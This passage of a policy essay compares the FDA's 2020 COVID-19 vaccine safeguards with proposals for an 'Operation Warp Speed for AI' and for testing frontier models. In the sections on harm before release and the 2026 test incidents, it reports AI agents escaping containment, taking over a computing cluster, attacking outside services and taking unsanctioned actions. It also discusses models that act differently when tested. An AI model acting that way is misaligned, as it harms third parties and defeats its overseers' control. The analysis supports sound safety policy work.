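The FDA published the papers on 6 October. Hahn told the White House they were coming but did not ask for permission. Later that day, Meadows phoned to say the formal guidance now had approval. On Twitter, Trump called it "another political hit job" that would make it harder to approve vaccines before Election Day.

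Dropping the follow-up requirement would probably not have put a vaccine into use before the election on 3 November. The FDA took 21 days to review Pfizer's application. At that pace, Pfizer would have had to apply by 13 October, almost four weeks before it had any efficacy results. By then, the median volunteer could have had only about three and a half weeks of follow-up after the second dose, well short of the six weeks in which the FDA expected most side effects to appear. To get a vaccine before the election, the White House would also have had to weaken the efficacy standard or the review.

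Because of the requirement, Pfizer waited eleven days after announcing its first results before it applied, while more than a thousand Americans a day were dying of COVID-19. Elected leaders and their staff could also reasonably ask why the FDA had chosen 60 days and not 45. But Marks pointed out to Hahn that month that the World Health Organization was proposing to require more safety data than the FDA wanted. Trump's own complaint was about Election Day, and he offered no scientific reason for a shorter wait.

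### A joint pledge and threats to resign

On 8 September, while the guidance was still under discussion, nine companies promised to seek authorisation only after a Phase 3 trial had shown their vaccines to be safe and effective. They were AstraZeneca, BioNTech, GSK, Johnson & Johnson, Merck, Moderna, Novavax, Pfizer and Sanofi. Together they were developing all six of the programme's vaccine candidates, so the White House had no other American supplier to turn to.

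The companies had good commercial reasons to sign the pledge. They sell many products that depend on people's trust, and a dangerous vaccine from one company could have damaged the others. Federal law protected them from most injury lawsuits, so reputation was a larger part of what they had to lose. Signing together also gave each company less reason to fear losing the race to a less careful rival, because the rival had publicly made the same promise.

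The pledge was not legally binding, however, and it did not say how long companies should watch for side effects. A company with good early results could have kept the pledge and still applied after a month of follow-up. So the pledge made it harder to release a vaccine without Phase 3 evidence but could not have replaced the FDA's requirement.

On 14 August, Marks told officials, academics and drug company executives on a call that he would resign if the administration forced through an unproven vaccine. He confirmed this to Reuters a week later, as Levine and Taylor reported in *Top FDA official says would resign if agency rubber-stamps an unproven COVID-19* (2020). Marks said that he had faced no political pressure so far, and that he would object just as strongly if someone delayed a good vaccine for political gain. Slaoui, the programme's chief adviser, told the journal Science in September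 that he too would resign over undue interference.

Marks, the FDA's chief vaccine scientist, said that resigning over an authorisation would "indicate to the American public that there's something wrong". His resignation would not have stopped the authorisation, because the government could have appointed someone else. But it would have made the authorisation much less useful to Trump's officials, who needed tens of millions of people to volunteer for an injection.

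Others made early authorisation politically riskier still. On 29 September, seven former FDA commissioners published a column in The Washington Post accusing the administration of undermining the agency, and Marks publicly thanked one of them, according to RAPS's *Former commissioners call on administration to end FDA criticism*. New York and a group of western states led by California said they would have their own experts review any vaccine. These reviews gave doubtful residents a second opinion, but they may also have strengthened the impression that people could not rely on the FDA.

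### The public hearings and the call to Hahn

The FDA's vaccine advisory committee, a panel of outside experts, questions the company and the agency's reviewers in public. It first met about COVID-19 vaccines on 22 October to discuss general standards, and several members thought two months of follow-up was too short. On 10 December it considered Pfizer's application. The FDA had published its own analysis of the trial two days earlier, and anyone could watch the meeting online. The members voted 17 to 4, with one abstention, that the benefits outweighed the risks for people aged 16 or over. A week later, they supported Moderna's vaccine 20 to 0, with one abstention.

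The committee could not bind the FDA, and it had little chance to change the result because it met after FDA staff had spent weeks with the data. The committee mainly helped by making it risky to hide a weakness. Reviewers knew that independent scientists would read their analysis within days, and an official who overruled them would have had to explain why.

By December, the White House was complaining about a much smaller delay. Britain authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 2 December, and Meadows called Hahn and Marks to his office the same day. On the evening of the advisory meeting, Hahn told Meadows that the FDA had decided to authorise the vaccine. The next morning, Trump tweeted that Hahn should get the vaccines out "NOW".

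Press reports that day said Meadows had told Hahn to resign if the FDA did not authorise the vaccine by the evening. Hahn called the reports untrue at the time, and the FDA authorised the vaccine that night. In 2022 he was less definite, telling the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis that Meadows had been "very demonstrative" and had made an unfinished remark that might have concerned Hahn's job, then hung up when Hahn asked what he meant.

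The threat, if Meadows made it, was improper, but it came after the FDA had gathered its evidence, received its advisers' vote and made its decision. It could at most have changed the hour of the announcement, so it is poor evidence that the FDA could resist a direct order to authorise an unproven vaccine. Nobody gave such an order in 2020, partly because the autumn's dispute had made clear how damaging it would be.

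### Did Pfizer hold back its results?

Trump made the opposite charge as soon as Pfizer announced its results, six days after the election. He said Pfizer and the other companies had lacked the courage to announce a vaccine before the vote. The strongest evidence for a delay comes from Pfizer's own account of its trial.

Pfizer had planned its first efficacy check at 32 cases, and its chief executive, Albert Bourla, had predicted a result by the end of October. The health news site STAT reported on 9 November that Pfizer and BioNTech had decided late in October to drop that check after discussions with the FDA, which wanted more cases. Pfizer kept participants' samples in storage during the discussions and did not begin testing them until 4 November, the day after the election. On 9 November, Pfizer announced that there were 94 cases by the time the monitoring board met the day before, and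 that the vaccine appeared more than 90 percent effective.

If Pfizer had kept to its original plan, the world would probably have known in October, before voting in the US election ended, that the vaccine worked. Under that plan, the vaccine would have passed with 6 cases among vaccinated people and 26 in the placebo group, an efficacy of 77 percent (95 percent interval about 43 to 92 percent). That result would have met the FDA's numerical standard.

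But there was also a good reason to wait for more cases. Doctors could have learned little about severe illness or older people from 32 cases, and many people would have doubted an announcement in the last week of the campaign. Pfizer could not have applied for authorisation in October anyway, because it did not expect to have the required safety data until the third week of November, as Bourla had said publicly on 16 October. The company's decision therefore probably delayed the news by a week or two without delaying the vaccine.

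The later evidence about motive is thin. It concerns Philip Dormitzer, who helped lead Pfizer's vaccine research and moved to GSK in 2021. According to Fierce Pharma's *House lawmakers probe claim Pfizer delayed COVID vaccine data until after 2020* (2025), GSK told Congress that shortly after Trump won the 2024 election, Dormitzer was visibly upset and asked a human resources employee if he could move to Canada because he feared an investigation. When asked why, he reportedly said something like "Let's just say it wasn't a coincidence, the timing of the vaccine". GSK did not say that he had implicated Bourla.

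That is one person's memory of an ambiguous remark made four years after the event, and GSK was suing Pfizer over mRNA patents at the time. Grayer's *House GOP requests records from Pfizer CEO and former executive* reports that Dormitzer says he and his colleagues did everything they could to reach the FDA as early as possible, and that Bourla has said politics played no part.

GSK took the matter to federal prosecutors in New York in late 2024. The Republican-led House Judiciary Committee (2025) was also looking into it by April 2025, when GSK answered its request for details. In May the committee asked Bourla and Dormitzer for documents, and on 30 June it subpoenaed Dormitzer for documents and testimony. It had not subpoenaed Pfizer, which had already given it some information. In July, Dormitzer wrote to the committee that the accusation was a "false conspiracy theory", according to Bloomberg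 Law's *Ex-Pfizer Doctor Tells Congress He Didn’t Delay Covid Shot Data* (2025). Neither inquiry is known to have produced charges or a published finding.

The dispute still exposes a weakness in the arrangement. In 2020 most people were watching for politicians who wanted to release a vaccine too soon, and far fewer for a company or regulator that might hold back good news. The decision to leave samples untested became public only after the election. A written schedule for testing samples and announcing results would have protected Pfizer from the suspicion that it had delayed its results.

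### The military's part

STAT counted about 60 military officials, many of whom had no background in health care, among the roughly 90 people on the programme's leadership chart. They handled contracts, supplies and delivery, while the FDA judged whether the vaccines were safe and effective. Perna could have trucks and doses ready, but he could not send the doses to vaccination sites until the FDA authorised the vaccine.

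In late 2017, Congress passed a defence bill that would have let the Pentagon authorise unapproved medical products for troops. It then cancelled that provision through a separate law, which instead required the FDA to help speed up products the military urgently needed. The military's requests could therefore change the FDA's priorities, but the FDA still decided which products to authorise.

Operation Warp Speed suggests that military involvement need not weaken safety testing. In 2020 the army's logistics skills were useful, and its officers had no special reason to want a particular vaccine to pass. Officials could also publish all the important evidence, because vaccine trials contain no military secrets.

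Operation Warp Speed is much weaker evidence about a technology that the armed forces want for themselves. They would then have an interest in the technology passing its tests, and secrecy could keep outside experts from checking the results. An AI system built for defence might have both problems.

### Public trust and the programme's name

Polls show how much the public noticed the autumn's dispute. In May 2020, the Pew Research Center found that 72 percent of American adults would probably or definitely take a COVID-19 vaccine. By September the share had fallen to 51 percent, with drops of about 20 points among both Republicans and Democrats. In the September poll, 78 percent worried more that approval would come too fast than too slowly. A KFF poll that month found that 62 percent feared political pressure would lead the FDA to rush approval.

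Some critics blamed the programme's name, which Marks had suggested. *Warp speed* was a good name for persuading factories and officials to hurry, but it drew attention to the speed that worried people about the vaccine. HHS then had to explain repeatedly that the speed came from spending money early and running steps in parallel, which would have been easier with a duller name.

But the name stayed the same throughout, so it cannot explain much of the change in the polls. Willingness to be vaccinated fell over the summer and recovered to 60 percent in Pew's November survey, after Pfizer and Moderna had announced their results. One would expect this recovery if people were reacting to the evidence and to the end of the election campaign. Some of the public's wariness was also reasonable, since the president was openly attacking the rule that protected them.

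Low public trust also helped the FDA. Officials could see that a vaccine backed by doubtful evidence would go unused, and Hahn used this argument against changing the guidance. A government that could release a product without asking millions of people to accept it would have felt much less pressure to get sound evidence first.

### Governments that did not wait

Russia registered its Sputnik V vaccine on 11 August 2020, when its developers had tested it on 76 people and its Phase 3 trial had not begun. President Vladimir Putin announced the decision and said one of his daughters had taken the vaccine. A Russian association of companies that run clinical trials had asked the health ministry to wait for Phase 3 results. But the Gamaleya Institute, which developed the vaccine, belonged to the same ministry that registered it.

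The vaccine turned out to be promising, and its developers reported 91.6 percent efficacy in February 2021. But outside scientists found inconsistencies in the published data and asked for the full records, which they did not get. Brazil's regulator refused to allow imports that April because it considered the evidence on quality and safety inadequate. The World Health Organization has never approved the vaccine for emergency use.

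Russia gained very little time by registering Sputnik V early. It still had to manufacture the doses, so it did not begin large-scale vaccination until early December 2020, within days of Britain and the United States. In a Levada Center poll in early 2021, 62 percent of Russians said they were unwilling to take the vaccine. General distrust of the state was probably part of the reason, so the early registration does not fully explain their reluctance.

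China went further in practice, giving people vaccines before any Phase 3 results for them had been published. On 25 June 2020 its military approved a vaccine developed by a military research institute and the company CanSino for use in the armed forces. In July the government began giving other experimental vaccines to groups such as medical workers and people travelling abroad. The state-owned company Sinopharm said in November that about a million people had received its vaccines under this emergency programme.

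No safety disaster followed, but early vaccination was a less attractive gamble for most recipients than it would have been in the United States. China had so few infections by the summer that companies had to run their Phase 3 trials in other countries. Someone who stayed in China was taking an unknown risk for a small immediate benefit. Early recipients also could not know how well they were protected. A Brazilian trial later found that Sinovac's vaccine, which was also in the emergency programme, had an efficacy of only 50.4 percent against symptomatic illness, though it protected better against severe disease.

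Rivalry with China could also have pushed the United States to hurry. In September 2020, KFF Health News carried a warning from David Fidler, an expert on global health, that China might finish first and use its doses to gain influence while the United States had nothing to offer. American officials certainly wanted to win, but cutting the trials short would have been a poor way to do it, because a vaccine's value abroad also depended on foreign regulators accepting it.

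The American swine flu campaign of 1976 is a harder case, because the government first tested the vaccine in trials with several thousand volunteers. After an outbreak at an army base in New Jersey killed one soldier that winter, President Gerald Ford announced in March that the government would vaccinate every American. When insurers refused to cover the manufacturers, Congress accepted liability for injuries. Vaccination began in October, and about 45 million people received the vaccine in ten weeks.

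The epidemic never came, and in December the government stopped the campaign because some vaccinated people had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The vaccine seems to have caused about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, far too few for the trials to detect. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, whom the health secretary asked to review the campaign, argued in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978) that officials had wrongly tied the decision to make the vaccine to the decision to use it. Officials could have stockpiled doses and waited to see whether the virus spread.

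Operation Warp Speed kept the decision to buy a vaccine separate from the decision to use it. The government bought doses in the summer of 2020 and could still refuse to use them in December, as it did with AstraZeneca's. In the 1976 swine flu campaign, separating the two decisions would have helped only if someone had also asked whether the danger justified vaccination, which scientists could not have learned from the vaccine trials, however carefully they ran them.

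### Which protections mattered most?

The table compares these cases with the FDA's other contested authorizations of 2020, for hydroxychloroquine and convalescent plasma.

| Case | Written standard set in advance | Decision-maker separate from developer | Detailed trial data public before use | Open resistance to haste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US COVID-19 vaccines | Yes | Yes | Yes | Company pledge and threats to resign |
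| US hydroxychloroquine and plasma | Only the loose statutory test | Partly, since HHS requested hydroxychloroquine | No | Some government scientists objected |
| Sputnik V | None that required Phase 3 results | No | No | Trial companies asked for a delay |
| Chinese emergency use | None that required Phase 3 results | Not for the military's vaccine | No | Little in public |
| US swine flu, 1976 | Yes, for an influenza vaccine | Yes | Yes | Insurers refused cover |

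The most informative comparison is with the FDA's decisions on COVID-19 treatments, because the president, the commissioner and the agency were the same. The FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine in March after Trump had promoted it, then revoked the authorisation in June once the evidence no longer supported the drug. In August, Trump accused the agency of delaying treatments for political reasons. A few days later, on the eve of the Republican convention, the FDA authorised convalescent plasma. The commissioner, Stephen Hahn, badly overstated its benefit at a White House press conference and apologised the next day.

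Marks's centre also handled plasma, so a principled official was not enough. Unlike plasma, the vaccines had a published standard that required a large trial, manufacturers who would suffer if the product failed, and a scheduled public hearing. Officials could give in on plasma by reading uncertain data generously, and outsiders would struggle to say exactly which rule they had broken. To give in on vaccines, officials would have had to remove a number from a document that the companies had already seen.

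The written standard was therefore probably the most important protection, though it could not have worked alone. It came from scientists who did not answer to the vaccine's developers, companies had reason to follow it, and publication made evasion visible. Five cases are too few to measure how much each of these mattered. The FDA also showed some firmness without a public standard when it refused to authorise hydroxychloroquine again, despite a summer of pressure from White House adviser Peter Navarro and his allies.

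All these protections depended on political leaders caring whether the public and scientists believed them. Hahn told the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis that Congress should strongly consider making the FDA independent of HHS, which Congress has not done. In March 2025, an HHS official reportedly told Marks to resign or be fired (Reuters, *Top vaccine official Peter Marks forced out at FDA, WSJ reports*). Marks resigned and accused Kennedy in his letter of wanting "subservient confirmation of his misinformation and lies". The letter attracted wide attention, but Kennedy kept his job and ended the mRNA projects five months later.

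## What would a Warp Speed for AI speed up, and could testing run alongside it?

People who call for a Warp Speed for AI variously want more capable AI sooner, faster research into making AI safe, or AI put to work on problems such as cancer. The vaccine programme saved time by making doses while the trials were running. An AI developer can save very little that way, because copying a finished model takes almost no time. The model may also do harm before testing is finished. But a government could start paying now for secure buildings and trained testers, which take years to arrange.

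President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, has 120 days to recommend what role the federal government should play in AI, according to Wasinger and Yang (2026) in *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*.

### Faster capability

*We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), a Washington Examiner piece by the economist and AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye, makes the plainest call to speed up AI capabilities. Laye wants an AI system that can do machine-learning research well enough to fit ten years of progress into one. Forecasters at a think tank's workshop called such a system AIR-10. Laye would leave most of the work to private companies. The government would define the goal and the tests for reaching it, fund a few ambitious projects, coordinate computing power, and protect the laboratories from spies. He is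 "certain" that this would produce AIR-10 within a year.

Laye gives no evidence for that certainty. The tests he mentions seem meant to show whether a system has reached the goal, and he proposes no safety standard for it to meet before anyone uses it. He borrows the vaccine programme's urgency and coordination but leaves out the safety testing that its defenders most admire.

An automated researcher also fits the model poorly by the standards of people who have studied it. *How to Replicate the Success of Operation Warp Speed* (Robertson and Wu, 2023), a Federation of American Scientists paper, requires that most of the people involved agree on an urgent and specific goal, and that the basic research already be done, leaving only product development and scaling up. *How To Reuse the Operation Warp Speed Model* (2023), from the Institute for Progress, an innovation policy think tank, similarly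 limits the model to narrow goals that need no major breakthrough. In Statecraft's *How to Replicate Operation Warp Speed*, Alex Azar, the health secretary in 2020, argues that the model would not work for Alzheimer's disease.

AIR-10 is more specific than "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a term that Laye admits is hard to define, but there is no agreement that anyone should hurry towards AIR-10. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, signed a letter to the US government. According to an August 2026 report by the Institute for Progress, they asked it to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research. Basic safety research is also unfinished. OpenAI has written that it does not yet know how to get safely to AI that fully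 automates its own improvement, and that it cannot assume safety work will keep up.

The government also has less to add to AI than it did to vaccines. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to automate AI research fully by 2028, and are pursuing that goal without a federal programme. If the government joined in, it would be hard to show that it had sped anything up, just as it is hard to show that Warp Speed sped up Pfizer's vaccine. Public money mattered more to Moderna, which was short of capital, but the leading AI companies have no trouble finding investors.

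Laye's best argument is about security. He reports that the workshop found private AI companies poorly prepared for spying by other governments and saw a role for the state in protecting them. This protection would be worth providing even if the government did not want to speed up AI development.

### Buying the technology or building it

The vaccine programme's planners almost named it "Manhattan Project II". Dartmouth's *Accelerating Innovation Based on Pandemic Lessons* (2024) compares the decision to back six vaccines with the government's wartime pursuit of three approaches to the atomic bomb. Some planners also imagined federal control from end to end, but the team soon decided that drug companies would be faster, according to Adam Boehler in the Washington Examiner's *A founding member of Operation Warp Speed’s advice to the Biden administration* (2021).

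In the Manhattan Project, the government directed the work, owned the bomb and decided when to use it, all in secret. Under Operation Warp Speed in 2020, companies developed the vaccines, the government bought them and the FDA judged them. The FDA and the buyers belonged to the same department, so they were not fully independent of each other, but the scientists who reviewed the vaccines had not helped develop them. A state that builds advanced AI itself would have to judge its own product, probably without letting outsiders see the evidence.

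*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) examines what might happen if the US government took direct control of building AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental work. Its first recommendation is that the project continuously assess whether it is on track to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. The advice is sensible, but officials who have promised the president a result will find it hard to report that they are off track.

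Direct government control has some advantages. One heavily guarded site may be easier to defend than several company campuses, and a single project would have no domestic rivals to beat by skipping tests. But it would be hard to set up in practice because most leading researchers work for a few private companies. The forecasters Laye cites also doubted that the government could manage such a project directly.

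### Faster safety research

Despite its title, the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), by Samuel Hammond, proposes a joint venture with private companies. The government would compel the leading AI companies to disclose their plans in confidence and work together on safety. It would also build data centres with no connection to outside networks and require companies to train and test risky models there. Outside scientists would get facilities to study how large models work.

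Hammond would sort AI work by risk, as biologists sort laboratories. Companies could freely build products on existing models. Companies developing models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, the leading model at the time, would have to disclose their plans, accept safety tests and audits, and keep the models private. The riskiest training runs could take place only in the government's data centres. He expected officials to adjust these thresholds as the technology changed, and they would have had to by now because the leading models of 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4.

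But Hammond also wants the government to train models more powerful than companies can profitably build, including some it has reason to think are dangerous. He argues that this would give years of warning about what was coming, and that it is better to discover a hostile AI inside a secure laboratory than outside one. His plan would therefore speed up capabilities as well as safety work, and it would be safe only if the laboratory were secure. The argument has also weakened since 2023. Hammond put the cost of training GPT-4 at no more than $200 million, which a government could easily have exceeded. Companies have since spent so much that a state would struggle to get years ahead of them.

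The Institute for Progress (2025) made a more limited proposal in a submission to the White House. It argued that private companies had greatly improved what AI can do without matching advances in making it reliable and secure, so federal money should go to four large research projects:

- **Interpretability**, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, on the scale of the Human Genome Project.
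- **Hardware security**, including chips and server enclosures that resist tampering.
- **Formal verification**, in which engineers prove mathematically that software is free of certain faults.
- **A pilot data centre** secure enough to withstand routine attacks by the most capable foreign hackers.

The Federation of American Scientists has published related proposals, including *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* and *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*. According to Clark (2026, *Import AI 473*), the research organisation RAND has recommended that the United States spend money now, partly on AI safety and on technology for checking international agreements, to keep its options open.

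These plans fit the vaccine model better than Laye's does, because the market rewards safety research less than it rewards capability. Some fit better than others. Building a secure data centre is mostly an engineering job, and formal verification already works on a small scale, though one small operating-system core took five years to verify. Interpretability may still need a scientific breakthrough, and there is no agreed way to tell when a model is understood well enough.

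### Paying for safety tools in advance

The government could also promise to buy safety tools through an advance market commitment. This works like the vaccine purchase agreements but can cover products that nobody has invented yet, as Stan explains in *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)*. In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, Kraprayoon (2025) proposes using these commitments for AI, along with the flexible contracts that the vaccine programme used.

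Suppose a company could build a tool for finding backdoors, which are changes that make a model misbehave when it receives a secret signal. If the work costs $50 million and has a one in five chance of success, the company would need a promised reward of at least $250 million for success to take the risk alone.

The buyer has to be able to tell whether the tool works. In 2020, clinical trials and the FDA determined whether the vaccines worked. To test the backdoor tool, judges could hide backdoors in some models, leave others clean, and count the tool's hits and false alarms. To test a secure data centre, they could hire skilled hackers to attack it. It is much harder to write a contract for a tool that "explains" a model, because a convincing explanation may still be wrong.

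Kraprayoon would use advance commitments only for clear technical milestones, such as a secure environment for large training runs, and would fund basic research through quick grants. The Institute for Progress would also use advance commitments for interpretability, and have defence and intelligence agencies specify what they want. Kraprayoon's approach is safer, because a company that can earn $250 million by passing a vague test will focus on passing it.

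### Faster uses

The Genesis Mission, the federal government's largest effort of this kind, speeds up the use of AI in science. The Energy Department leads it under a November 2025 executive order. In July 2026 the White House announced that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion, as Dahlkamp (2026) reported in *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research*. Officials chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications. According to The Next Web's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, the largest award is $60 million for a three-year project that will use AI to help design, license, manufacture and operate nuclear reactors.

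The vaccine model works well here because most of these products still have to pass existing tests. A drug that AI discovers needs human trials like any other, and a company could build the factory while the trials run. The nuclear project needs more care, because if AI helps prepare a reactor's licence application, the regulator has to check that work without relying on the same AI.

In Townhall, Joel Thayer, an adviser at the America First Policy Institute, calls for the Genesis Mission to cure cancer before the end of Trump's term. He also wants AI companies to devote at least 75 percent of their computing power to serving users. He cites an estimate that they now devote less than 40 percent to running their models for any purpose. His plan would speed up the use of AI while slowing the race to build systems that improve themselves.

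The cancer goal is unrealistic. Robertson and Wu use cancer as their example of a problem too broad for the vaccine model, because it is many diseases that need different research. The trials would also take too long. Suppose researchers need four years to find a drug and eight to test it. If AI cuts the search to one year, patients wait nine years instead of twelve, and most of that wait is for evidence that only human patients can provide.

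### Testing on the critical path

Making a product during its trial saves only the time that the shorter step takes. Copying a trained AI model to another data centre might take a day. If testing takes three months, doing both at once would save one day.

Skipping tests is more tempting in AI than it was with vaccines. An AI developer that cuts its tests from three months to one can offer the model to its customers about two months earlier, while a shorter vaccine trial in 2020 would have helped only as many people as the first doses could cover.

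Running a model for millions of people takes a lot of chips and electricity, and these can run short. In 2026 the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give 70 more organisations early access to its Mythos model. According to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, one concern was whether the company had enough computing power to serve both its existing Mythos users and the government. A company in that position could save time by adding capacity during the tests. But a data centre, unlike a batch of vaccine, can be used for more than one product, so developers can usually run a new model on the machines that ran the old one.

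An AI developer that waits for proper testing also loses some of its lead, and may release a model that is already behind a rival's. According to the figure the Institute for Progress uses, the length of the software tasks that leading models can complete doubles about every seven months. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, put the doubling time for a similar measure at 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). During a three-month test, the length of the tasks that the newest models can complete would grow by about a third at the slower rate and by nearly two-thirds at the faster one.

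The vaccine programme's method can still save time in preparing the tests. Suppose a developer needs six months to train a model, four months to design evaluations (structured tests of what the model can do or tends to do) and one month to run them. Doing these one after another takes eleven months. Designing the evaluations during training reduces that to seven without shortening any tests. Halving the month of testing would save only two weeks.

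The saving would be smaller in practice. Kraprayoon notes that AI systems develop unexpected abilities as they grow, so testers can't design every evaluation before seeing the finished model. They can examine unfinished versions during training, but those may behave differently from the final one. Some of the four months would therefore have to come after training.

### What could start early

The best candidates for early spending take a long time to build and do little harm if nobody ends up needing them.

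| What to start early | What the proposals suggest | If AI progress slows |
|---|---|---|
| Government testers | At least $84 million a year and 184 staff | They can still test existing models |
| Secure data centre | A pilot site run by the Department of Defense | It can still protect sensitive work |
| Verification equipment | Test sites, prizes and a fully verifiable data centre | Some may go unused |
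| Researchers | A fellowship and grants costing about $40 million a year | They can do other security work |
| Power and large data centres | Zones for clusters of at least 5 gigawatts | Companies may have too much capacity |

The testers would work for the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), known as CAISI until 2026. The proposed $84 million is less than half of one percent of the vaccine programme's $18 billion budget. The Institute for Progress calls that sum a minimum and also wants the centre to place staff inside AI companies. The vaccine programme similarly stationed Army officers and government scientists in vaccine plants so that its leaders learned of problems quickly. Experienced testers are scarce because most people with the right skills already work for AI companies, so the centre could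 not hire them at once in an emergency, even with more money.

Verification means checking what a developer is doing with its computers without seeing its secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that, with serious effort, countries could probably verify compliance with rules on AI work in data centres within a few years. One scheme would need special equipment in the data centres and a separate centre that both sides had checked. The Institute for Progress' *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* suggests that similar equipment could let a developer prove that its model had passed certain safety tests. This would make it easier for a company to wait for safety tests, since it could see that its rivals were waiting too.

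Data centres and power stations are the closest match to the vaccine factories, but they are the weakest candidates for public money. Companies are already building them at their own risk, and the same machines that run a tested model can train a more powerful one. The Institute for Progress deals with this partly by proposing that companies meet strict security requirements in return for faster permits and priority for turbines and transformers under the Defense Production Act. That bargain is reasonable if inspectors check a company's security before it receives the benefits. At Emergent's Baltimore plant, the government kept paying for capacity while the doses spoiled.

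### Harm before release

An unproven vaccine in a freezer harms nobody, but a trained AI model can do harm while it waits.

Thieves might steal the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that anyone would need to run a copy. The Institute for Progress reported in March 2025 that no AI training data centre could reliably withstand routine attacks from the most capable state hackers. But longer testing would add little to this danger, because a company that sells access to its model over the internet still has to guard the weights after release.

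Internal deployment, in which a developer uses a model in-house before or without releasing it, is a bigger problem for the comparison with vaccines. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, notes that developers often use new models for their own AI research before the public gets them. A model may therefore be writing the company's software while testers are still deciding whether it is safe. China did something similar in 2020 when it gave unproven vaccines to soldiers and medical workers, but most of the risk fell on the people who took them. An AI model used internally can also damage systems that belong to others.

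A test before public release can therefore come too late. Under agreements that AI companies made in 2026, government experts examine new models before public release, but officials do not block releases, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*. To protect against the risks of internal use as well, the most important tests would have to happen before the company's own staff start using the model.

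Backing several candidates helped the vaccine programme because it needed only one to succeed. Doing the same with dangerous AI models would add risk, since one failure may be enough to cause a disaster. A government that paid six companies to hurry would have six models to guard. If each model independently had a 5 percent chance of escaping its developer's control, the chance that at least one escaped would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 percent.

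### The test incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several AI models attacked real computer systems during tests. In the most serious case, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of their isolated environment and took over one of the company's computing clusters. They then attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents, which are copies of a model that can act on their own. It reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, though they should have been isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation would score them.

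The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible four days later, on 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Unlike the volunteers in a vaccine trial, Hugging Face had not agreed to take part.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests had been set up incorrectly. One of the models, Mythos 5, made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

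Government testers had trouble too. MINT Research's *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026) reports that AISI examined 122 test runs of seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. One of the 19 was an attempted software supply chain attack, or tampering with software that other people rely on. OpenAI's account of outside testing also describes a misconfigured test by the security firm Irregular.

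One AISI run in twelve is a high rate for a test that is supposed to be safe, but it is weak evidence about ordinary use. All these incidents happened in tests of hacking ability, where testers want the model to attack something. AISI had also connected the models to the internet and switched off classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. A test in which a model only answers chemistry questions would carry much less risk of this kind.

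The incidents also differ in how easily the testers could have prevented them. Anthropic's and Irregular's involved mistakes in test setup, which more careful staff might have avoided. OpenAI's is more worrying because its agents got past barriers meant to contain them. Together, the incidents are strong evidence that testing an AI model can itself expose the public to harm, and that even specialists do not always notice in time.

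### Containment and staged access

Supporters of a fast programme can reply that better containment would keep an untested model from doing harm outside, much as untested vaccine doses can be kept in a freezer. Hammond's air-gapped data centres are the most direct way to do this. Without an internet connection, OpenAI's agents could have caused trouble inside the building but could not have reached Hugging Face. A government site would also let several companies share secure facilities that none of them might want to pay for alone.

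An air gap makes some tests less realistic. Testers who want to know how a model behaves online have to build an imitation of the internet, and the model may behave differently if the imitation is poor. Staff also have to move software and results in and out, and each transfer is a chance for a mistake. These problems seem to justify spending more on the test site, but they don't justify connecting a model that nobody yet understands to the real internet.

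Staged access means releasing a model to a few users before everyone else, so that problems can be found while they affect only a small group. Anthropic did this with its Mythos preview, much as Janssen began its vaccine trial with lower-risk adults. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can also withdraw it from every user within minutes, which is impossible with a vaccine that has already been injected. The developer loses that option if it publishes the weights or someone steals them.

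However, limiting the number of users does not limit what the model can do for each of them. The attack on Hugging Face involved no public users. Staged access therefore protects well against misuse by customers but poorly against a model that acts by itself. It works best after testers have examined the model at a contained site.

Containment and staged access could restore much of the separation that the vaccine programme had, but the developer would also have to stop using the model for its own research until testing ended. That would be a large sacrifice, because a model that speeds up AI research is most valuable to the company that has it first. A company might accept a few weeks' wait if its rivals had to wait too, but it would be much less willing if they did not.

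Testing alongside development would become harder if AI research itself sped up. In the Institute for Progress's most worrying scenario, jumps in ability as large as the one Mythos brought could come every week or even every day. If they came weekly, a model would be several generations out of date by the end of a four-week test. The developer would then have to pause its research for each test or use models still in testing to help build new ones.

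## What would a Phase 3 trial of an AI system look like?

A Phase 3 trial of an AI system would compare a fixed version of the system with an alternative, count harms that investigators had defined in advance, and include enough realistic use to reveal the common harms. AI testers have already done most of these things separately. Blinding is the hardest feature to copy, because a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Governments also haven't agreed on a result that a model must achieve before release, whereas the FDA required a COVID-19 vaccine to be at least 50 percent effective.

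| Feature | COVID-19 vaccine trial | Test of a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
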